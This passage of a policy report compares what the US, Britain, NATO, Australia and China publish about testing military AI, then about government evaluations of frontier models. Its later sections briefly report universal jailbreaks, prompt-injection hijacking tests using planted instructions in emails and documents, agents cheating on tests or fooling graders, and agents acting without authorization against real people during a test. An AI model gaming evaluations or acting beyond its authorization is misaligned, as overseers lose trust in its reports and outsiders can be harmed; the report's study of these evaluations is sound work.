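- performance in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, including a search for behavior nobody anticipated;
- repeated attempts to break in through the drone's networks and software;
- the robustness of the AI, measured against the design requirements;
- how quickly engineers can reprogram the algorithms with new data;
- after initial operational testing, whether software changes have weakened critical safety features.

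The reprogramming test matters because a recognizer that striped hulls confuse stays dangerous until somebody can correct it.

The Navy applies for approval again before fielding the drone. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman sign a second time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research chief. They check that tests assessed the drone under realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will watch for changes in the drone's surroundings and data that could cause failures. If the Navy later substantially changes the drone's algorithms, targets or patrol waters, it has to start the approval process again.

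An outside reader can identify every step in this process but cannot tell how demanding it is. The Pentagon promises "sufficient confidence" that its weapons will work, and defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering must ensure that minimum thresholds for risk and reliability exist, but the directive contains none. A rival therefore cannot use the directive to work out how many trials the drone needs or how long they will take.

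The Pentagon does not publish most of the resulting records. Officials are meant to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, and testers collect data on systems already in service when DOT&E tells them to. But the directive does not require anyone to publish these records, the test results, the names of the weapons under review or the number that reviewers turned down. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews when the revision came out. More than three years later, Just Security could find no direct statement from the Pentagon that it was not deploying fully autonomous weapons, although Just Security read the directive to mean that the military did not currently authorize offensive ones.

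In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary may waive the review's senior approvals, but not the tests required by a separate part of the directive. However, the board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, including those in the directive. A foreign reader therefore cannot be sure that even the tests are compulsory. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers, which falls well short of publishing them.

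A Senate committee proposed a stronger remedy in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft defense bill would write the review process and test criteria into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Putting the review into law would remove it from the board's control. A rival would learn the most from the repository, if the Pentagon published any of it.

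### Test guidance and the staff to apply it

The directive leaves most of the methods to other documents. In December 2024 DOT&E issued DoD Manual 5000.101, a public manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The research and engineering office issued a guidebook on developmental testing in early 2025, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has released toolkits for testers. The guidance covers topics such as choosing representative data, testing operators and software together, and retesting after an update. A single passing score would make little sense for systems as different as a missile interceptor and a program that schedules repairs, so the rigor of each test still depends on unpublished plans.

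In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin examined how well the Pentagon could carry out guidance of this kind. Several of his recommendations address basic needs, such as telling testers which parts of a system use AI. He wants contracts to require developers to disclose this, because "hidden AI" can otherwise reach testers and users who are unaware of it. Testers also need measurable versions of the Pentagon's ethical principles. For example, they cannot test whether a drone is "equitable", as one principle requires, until someone defines the word as a performance measure. Wallin also called for common simulation tools that the Pentagon has checked against reality, so that programs do not each build their own.

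These gaps limit what a rival can learn from the public rules. A sincere government can publish a requirement for rigorous AI testing and still field an untested recognizer because the contractor never disclosed it. The gap between guidance and practice that Wallin describes comes largely from a lack of tools, information and expertise, so publishing more guidance would not close it.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's bill would meanwhile make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

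The CDAO, which the directive makes responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons, has lost some of its independence. A 2021 memo had made its chief the department's senior official for data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO now answers to the research office, although the directive lists them as separate members of the group that reviews autonomous weapons. The move may well have sent "strong signals to the department" about the priority of applied AI, as Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

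An audit by the Government Accountability Office gives some idea of practice inside the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The auditors surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

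The audit shows that a project's own officials may not know whether it meets published principles, and a rival reading the same principles from abroad is unlikely to know more. The ten projects it covered are too few to support a percentage for the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, so a poor answer does not show that a project breached Directive 3000.09.

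### The directive under revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but no update had been published by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest version rivals could read.

Trump kept the commitment to testing and evaluation but made some of the details less public. He ordered a classified annex to the memorandum and gave the National Security Agency's director and other officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House will review these methods "prior to publication, where appropriate", so foreign readers may see some of them or none. He also rescinded the previous administration's 2024 memorandum on national security AI and its associated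 guidance. A public framework released with that memorandum had set minimum testing practices for high-impact uses.

The memorandum is closer to the pattern that Horowitz and Scharre feared than Hegseth's strategy is. In it, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accused America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He did not mention the competitors' testing, and he may have wanted to speed up adoption regardless of what they did. But an official who believes the accusation has another reason to hurry, and the public record of Chinese practice contains little evidence to counter it.

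A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if a revised directive shortened testing and evaluation or sped up deployment.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, from weapons to office software. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks, write testable requirements, and keep checking the system throughout its life. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI, and more serious risks go to more senior officials. The level of approval therefore depends largely on how much harm a system could do, whereas the American rules start from how much it does without an operator. The British rules would cover the unarmed patrol drone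 that falls outside Directive 3000.09.

The current version dates from November 13, 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this version's standard of "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" in the ministry's broader AI policy. A foreign reader has to guess whether the difference in wording matters. Like the Pentagon, the ministry has published a process but not its results. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) still listed mandatory testing and transparency about implementation among the safeguards Britain should invest in. The government was then planning to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

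NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under the principle of reliability, systems should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout their lives. The 2024 revision called for a network of test and evaluation facilities across the alliance. NATO owns few weapons itself, so members do most of the testing under their own procedures. The principles help allies work together, but a rival would still need the testing rules of the navy that flies the patrol drone to judge it.

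Australia has explained its approach mainly in papers for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it described how its lawyers review new weapons, and in 2019 it set out the controls that apply from a weapon's design, through testing and acceptance, to its use in combat. These short papers explain when testing takes place, but not how many trials a weapon needs or what would count as failing.

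### China's public record

China's fullest public statement is its December 2021 position paper on regulating military applications of AI, which it submitted to a United Nations arms control conference. In it, China calls on states to make AI more secure, reliable and controllable, to improve their ability to assess its safety, and to make sure people can always halt a weapon. It also wants them to manage military AI by level and category (*fenji, fenlei guanli* in the Chinese text) to avoid immature technologies that could have serious consequences.

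A careful tester would agree with most of this, but the paper does not explain what the levels are, who assigns weapons to them, or which tests a technology must pass to count as mature. It also does not commit the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to a particular procedure. Its recommendations address "countries" in general, so a reader cannot tell whether they describe existing Chinese practice or an aspiration.

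A second Chinese paper, from July 2022, separates acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. The unacceptable kind is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China would rule out very little, and hardly any military would want such a weapon. The criteria could still be a starting point for tests. The invented navy, for instance, could order its drone to stop 3,000 times and count the failures. But China has not said how it checks its own weapons against these criteria. It restated its general position on military AI in an arms control white paper in November 2025.

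China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, put regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment (*Jundui zhuangbei shiyan jianding guiding*) into effect in February 2022. State media published summaries but not the full text. The summaries emphasized testing under realistic combat conditions and throughout the life of equipment. China also has a large body of national military standards, known as GJB, that cover equipment and software. Some are openly available, but many are not, and the public record does not include a detailed Chinese standard for approving an AI-enabled weapon.

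Foreign readers can therefore see the papers Chinese diplomats wrote for them, but not the rules Chinese testers must follow. For the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, the lack of published rules is only weak evidence that the tests are poor, and the PLA could have a strict unpublished procedure. But an American official who already suspects the PLA of cutting corners will find little in these papers to change that view.

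| Disclosure level | United States | Britain | NATO | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving authority | Names the posts, for autonomous weapons | Describes the roles | Leaves it to members | Outline only | Not public for AI weapons |
| Capabilities needing extra approval | Most weapons that select their own targets | Systems with more serious risks | None | None | Describes "unacceptable" weapons but no approval rule |
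| Policy and documentation standards | Detailed | Detailed | Principles | Outline | Principles, and a summary of the equipment-testing rules |
| Rigor criteria | In words, no general thresholds | In words, no general thresholds | None | None | None |
| Test procedures and baseline tests | General methods | General requirements | None | None | None |
| Summary results | Some, for named programs | None | None | None | None |
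| Full results and failures | None | None | None | None | None |
| Standing in late 2026 | 2023 directive, update overdue | November 2024 version, no known replacement | 2021 principles, strategy revised in 2024 | 2018 and 2019 papers, no known withdrawal | 2021 and 2022 papers, position restated in 2025 |

The American entry for summary results comes from DOT&E's annual report to Congress, which has a public version and discusses named weapons programs, sometimes bluntly. The report covers weapons of every kind, and few of its findings concern AI, but it still puts American disclosure a level or two above that of the other states here. DOT&E, which produces the report, has just lost half its staff.

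### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, to check whether they can lawfully use it. Britain, Australia and China are parties. The United States is not, but it has reviewed new weapons this way as a matter of policy since the 1970s. The treaty does not require parties to publish their findings.

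States that publish anything about their weapons reviews usually publish the procedure. Britain issued a booklet about its reviews in 2016, two years before Australia's paper. States publish findings on particular weapons much less often, and these tend to concern simple weapons. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army journal, printed a detailed legal analysis of a combat shotgun by W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the Army. Publishing it disclosed almost nothing sensitive because the effects of shotguns were already well known.

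The legal review of the patrol drone depends on its test results. Attackers have to distinguish military targets from civilians, so a lawyer needs to know how often the recognizer labels a ferry as a warship, and in what weather. If the lawyer approves the drone only for open water in clear conditions, an enemy who reads that restriction learns where and when its ships are safest. Publishing an honest review would therefore reveal about as much as publishing a summary of the test results, and possibly more.

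Governments have other reasons not to publish their reviews. Legal advice is normally confidential, and lawyers might write less candidly if they expected an adversary to read it. A published review could be used in a lawsuit or a war crimes investigation, or expose a contractor's trade secrets. It could also commit the government to a legal interpretation that it later regrets.

These objections apply mainly to publishing a complete review. A government could instead state that it had reviewed a named drone, and say which office did the review and whether the lawyers had seen test data from realistic conditions. That would be far less than the reasoning a skeptical rival would want, but it would show that the lawyers had some evidence to base their review on.

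### The military case for secrecy

Testers look for the conditions under which a weapon fails, and an enemy would want to know them too. DOT&E faced this problem with its annual report, and in early 2022 it began issuing a restricted version with details that the public one left out. Critics in Washington accused it of hiding bad news from taxpayers. Both sides had a point, since a paragraph about a radar's weakness can embarrass a contractor and also help an enemy pilot.

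Even the fact that a review has taken place can be sensitive. Directive 3000.09 can require a new review of an approved weapon if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from an enemy change substantially. If China started fitting its patrol boats with false deckhouses, and the Pentagon announced a new review of the drone four months later, Chinese officers could reasonably conclude that the deckhouses work.

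An enemy might also use a known weakness to cause an accident. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published questions that included whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts to provoke or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights. Someone who knew what made the drone mistake a ferry for a warship could cause that mistake off the coast of an ally.

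This is a strong argument against publishing results and a fair one against publishing a running list of reviews. It is much weaker against publishing a minimum standard for protecting civilians, such as a limit on how often a system may wrongly label something as military. The Pentagon may have avoided publishing such a standard for other reasons. It would be embarrassing if a weapon failed to meet the limit, and any limit above zero would be hard to defend after an accident.

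### Whom the documents are for

The American and British documents are instructions to staff. Directive 3000.09 assigns tasks to more than a dozen offices and is written for readers who already know what Milestone B is. Its only provision on public communication covers public affairs guidance. Its stated purposes do not include reassuring foreign militaries, although Scharre and Horowitz may well have hoped it would do so.

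Even Americans have had trouble understanding the directive. Ten years after the first version, CSIS still had to explain that it neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, written as the argument over the 2026 update began, called the directive "relatively obscure". A staff officer in Beijing working from a translation could easily misread it more seriously than people in Washington have.

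Some of the confusion comes from the directive's own terms. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. The answer could determine whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, and so whether it needed senior approval. A government writing for foreign readers would probably work through cases like this, because they show where the review requirement ends.

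Foreign readers see officials' speeches as well as the published rules. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A Chinese analyst may reasonably give more weight to a recent speech by the official in charge than to a three-year-old directive.

Chinese diplomats wrote their country's position papers for foreign governments, and these papers contain the least about testing. Australia's papers come closest to a compromise because they explain a working process to outsiders in a few pages, but they don't provide criteria that anyone could check.

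American intelligence analysts may read future documents of this kind closely. In his June memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to the United States. That order covers at least some foreign rules on AI, though analysts will be reading them for signs of danger.

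## What government institutes publish about testing frontier models

Governments reveal much more about how they test commercial AI than about how they test their own weapons. Britain's defense ministry has published no test results for a military AI system, but the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 commercial systems and released a long report on the results. The institute concentrates on frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

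These institutes can publish more easily than militaries because the weaknesses they find are in companies' products. A chatbot that is easy to trick is a problem for the company that made it, without making British military systems less safe. The institutes' results therefore reveal little about military testing, but they show foreign readers, in more detail than any of the military documents, how a government examines an AI system.

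### One British report and one American one

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pools two years of the institute's tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a single model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Companies let the British institute send questions to models running on the companies' computers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The institute often cannot retrain a model for a particular task, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate what models can do. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

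The institutes then choose which capabilities to measure. The British institute looks mainly for abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, or help an AI system escape human control. For biology, it wrote a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design. It also asks models to write laboratory instructions, which two AI graders score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means an essential step is missing. The institute had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory to check whether the scores were meaningful.

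Human baselines make it easier to tell whether a model's score is high. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 percent on the biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60 percent higher than that, or roughly 61 percent. The institute also found that non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

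In red teaming, British experts have found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse, for every system they tested. One model took 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

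| Step | British report | American report | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company interfaces, some before release | Downloaded weights, with server types and settings | Which companies gave the British early access |
| Capabilities measured | Six areas, from hacking to emotional dependence | General ability, hacking, hijacking, safeguards | Any score at which either government would object to a release |
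| Test tasks | Types of task and some numbers | A description of every benchmark | High-risk British tasks and private American ones |
| Human baselines | Experts' average scores | None, but comparisons with dated American models | Individual experts' answers |
| Red teaming | Time needed to break the safeguards | Success rates of known and new attacks | The British jailbreaks |
| Results | Trends, without model names | Scores and error margins for named models | Full records of the tests |

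Both institutes publish summary results and much of their testing procedure, so their disclosure level is higher than the Pentagon's for most weapons. But neither publishes a pass mark, so a foreign reader can learn that a model completed half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks but not whether British officials consider that acceptable.

The British report also leaves out the names of models and companies, so outsiders cannot check its numbers. The institute has named models elsewhere, including in its 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

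### Running the same test twice

In April 2024 the British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a method of scoring the answers. The software logs each run, so a second tester can see what the first one did. CAISI used Inspect for much of its work on GLM-5.2. The British institute has since released more of its tools, including an "Engineering Playbook" in June 2026, which it lists in *Updates on AISI's work*.

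Shared software and published tests let a rival repeat a trial, which it can almost never do with weapons. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit. A Chinese laboratory could download the same model and benchmark and run the test itself. It would have good reason to believe that part of the American report if it also got about 21 percent. If it got 35 percent, the two sides could compare logs and look for the cause.

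They would probably find one, because small choices change the scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. British testers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one model, and raised its hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench has also changed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks after the first report, lists it as 24 percent. The institutes did not explain the difference.

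A Chinese laboratory could not repeat the American half of the comparison, because CAISI measured the abilities of models such as Claude Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off, and the public has no access to those versions.

Published tests also become less reliable as they end up in training data, so CAISI keeps some tests private. One of them, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. On a well-known public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On PortBench, they scored 42 and 61 percent. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on some of the public test, or PortBench may require skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot see the tasks. PortBench is probably CAISI's best evidence about GLM-5.2, but skeptical Chinese readers have less reason to accept it than the rest of CAISI's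 evidence.

Both institutes have published problems with their own tests. CAISI gave examples of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, finding the answers to a test or fooling the program that graded it. The British institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Later that year it disclosed that, during a routine test, AI agents had acted without authorization against real people and organizations. It then described its security changes and investigated why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved this way.

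### The joint exercises

Ten governments and institutions have tried to make their tests more comparable through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had renamed it by early 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, and China is not a member.

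The members have held three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its tendency to add things that were not in a given text, and on its command of several languages. They ran the model on both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar Singaporean program. According to NIST, members recorded their methods so that they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results.

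The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy.

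Both people and an AI grader judged the answers, and they did not always agree. The AI grader's reliability also varied between languages. If one government used human graders and another used an AI grader, they could publish different safety scores for the same answers from the same model. If the governments distrusted each other, each might suspect the other of cheating.

In the third exercise, held in July 2025, the same nine participants tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking the models. The United States was a member of the network throughout but is not on the published lists of participants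 for the second and third exercises.

In July 2026 the network issued its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES 2026). Its members agreed that evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way but may sometimes prompt the models differently. A prompt that suits an American model may confuse a Chinese one, so using it for both could underestimate the Chinese model. Evaluators who want to know the most each model can do should look for the prompt that suits it best and record every change.

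The guide applies mainly to tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes red teaming and leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents. So the members have agreed less on the tests that would matter most in a dispute about a dangerous model than on the simplest ones. They plan to work on agents next.

### What China publishes about civilian models

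China is more open about testing civilian AI than military AI, and its rules contain the numbers that the British and American reports lack. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public must usually complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a document explaining how to carry out the assessment. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025.

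The 2024 document requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also has to show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Anyone can calculate from these figures that a model that gives acceptable answers exactly 90 percent of the time would pass the main test in about half its attempts, and one that does so 88 percent of the time would pass in only about 3 out of 100.

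The rule is strict mainly about what a model is allowed to say. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass. Foreign readers can learn from the rule that China can impose numerical tests on its companies before they release a product, but they learn much less about how China tests for the dangers that worry the British institute.

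The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and its misuse to make biological or chemical weapons, but it contains principles and countermeasures rather than test procedures. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the British report comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a technical report on tests of Chinese and foreign models in areas that included hacking, biology, persuasion and self-replication. The report set "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger, and found that no model had crossed a red line. The laboratory is not a regulator, and a foreign reader cannot tell whether the Chinese government would block a model that crossed one.

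China has no single body that does the work of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in some international discussions, is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research bodies. The state is still adding tests, and in July Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false model output stated as fact).

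Chinese companies themselves publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the day of release. The companies may well have run tests that they kept private, and those selling to the Chinese public would usually have been required to run tests. The count includes every release, so minor variants of older models probably lower the percentage.

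There are also signs of more caution. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). An American official wondering whether Chinese developers ever slow down for testing could learn more from that announcement than from most of the official documents.

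### When CAISI tests a Chinese model

By August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These reports reveal a lot about how the American government tests AI, but they are awkward as disclosures because the models belong to companies in a rival state.

To compare models, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

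p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the scores that best fit the results from many models and tasks, and converts them to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

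Readers have good reason to treat these reports as information. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, used the settings developers recommended and published its method. It also reported findings that an American official might have preferred to leave out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so its engineers and customers may have learned something useful from CAISI's tests.

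UK AISI's separate tests also support CAISI's findings. Both institutes judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, although UK AISI found a gap of nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap at five months on short hacking tasks. CAISI estimated eight months, but it was measuring ability across five fields, including mathematics and science.

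A Chinese reader could just as easily see the DeepSeek evaluations as an accusation. When NIST announced the first one in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of American and "adversary AI". He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's listed tasks include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so few people would trust it to be impartial.

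Some of the technical choices also favor the American models. CAISI tested their safeguards with the companies' extra filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 without added filters. This was sensible because people who download GLM-5.2 run it that way, and CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might produce different results. But these details probably wouldn't appear in a headline about weak Chinese safeguards.

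Politicians in both countries have made the suspicious reading more plausible. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Congress later paid to remove from American networks. It also warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is technically possible, but it means that a good test result provides little reassurance, even though a bad one confirms the danger.

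The Chinese business site Huxiu republished a translation of a CNAS report that urged the Commerce Department to assess the security risks of major Chinese models within 72 hours of release. The Chinese introduction to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) dismissed the various "security threats" as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. A reader who accepts this will see even a careful CAISI report as part of the campaign against China.

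The reports are more even-handed than the political statements around them. CAISI could make them more useful for building confidence by publishing equally detailed reports on American models and asking an institute in a country such as Singapore to repeat the tests. Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss testing before release, and Chinese officials may find those talks easier if American tests are not aimed mainly at Chinese products. But a perfectly fair report on a Chinese company's model might still give Washington new reasons to worry about Chinese carelessness, even if it reassured Beijing about American competence.

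### A classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump made part of American testing secret. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

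Companies can volunteer to have their models assessed. If a model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. China's registration system is therefore more compulsory than the American one, and its pass marks are also more public.

Trump did not explain in the order why the process should be classified, but some reasons are fairly obvious. A realistic hacking test may contain unfixed security flaws, and the NSA's choice of tasks could reveal which attack methods it knows about or uses. Secret tasks also stay useful for longer, and a company that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold.

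As with weapons, these reasons mostly justify hiding the tasks, not the standard. The order requires a classified process for setting the threshold and leaves open whether the public will see the threshold. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the order also left an important question unanswered, namely how officials would decide which models qualify. Officials can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that does not help a foreign government that wants to know what the United States considers dangerous.

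Institutes could instead publish the criteria and keep the tasks secret. Canada's AI safety institute recommends something similar for evaluators in general in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). It says evaluators should be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details, such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) also argued for sorting information by category, so that the two institutes would share some kinds with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

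The joint British and American report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, published seven weeks after Trump signed the order, suggests what a public criterion could look like. The institutes used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best models completed it in 6 and 7. Without teaching anyone how to break into a network, the government could announce that a model qualifies if it completes such an attack in at least half of its attempts.

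Applying a criterion like this would take more attempts than the institutes made. With 6 successes out of 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so it is unclear whether that model would qualify. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way would take about 92 attempts. The British institute estimated that one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so the whole test would cost less than $8,000. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than most real companies. The government would have to state those conditions along with the threshold, or foreign readers could easily assume that a model that can break into an undefended network can also break into a bank.

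## Publishing how AI systems are secured

A model that a government has tested thoroughly can still be stolen, and other states have reason to care because the thief may be a criminal gang or a third government that would use it against them. In June 2026, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials warned that the newest AI was about to make hackers much more capable, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). A badly guarded American model therefore endangers Chinese banks as well as American ones. US officials spoke that year of keeping such models away from non-state actors.

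Stealing a model is attractive because running one costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts training costs at about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had the weights of a similar model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. The owner cannot recover the stolen copy and may not notice the theft, since the original is still there.

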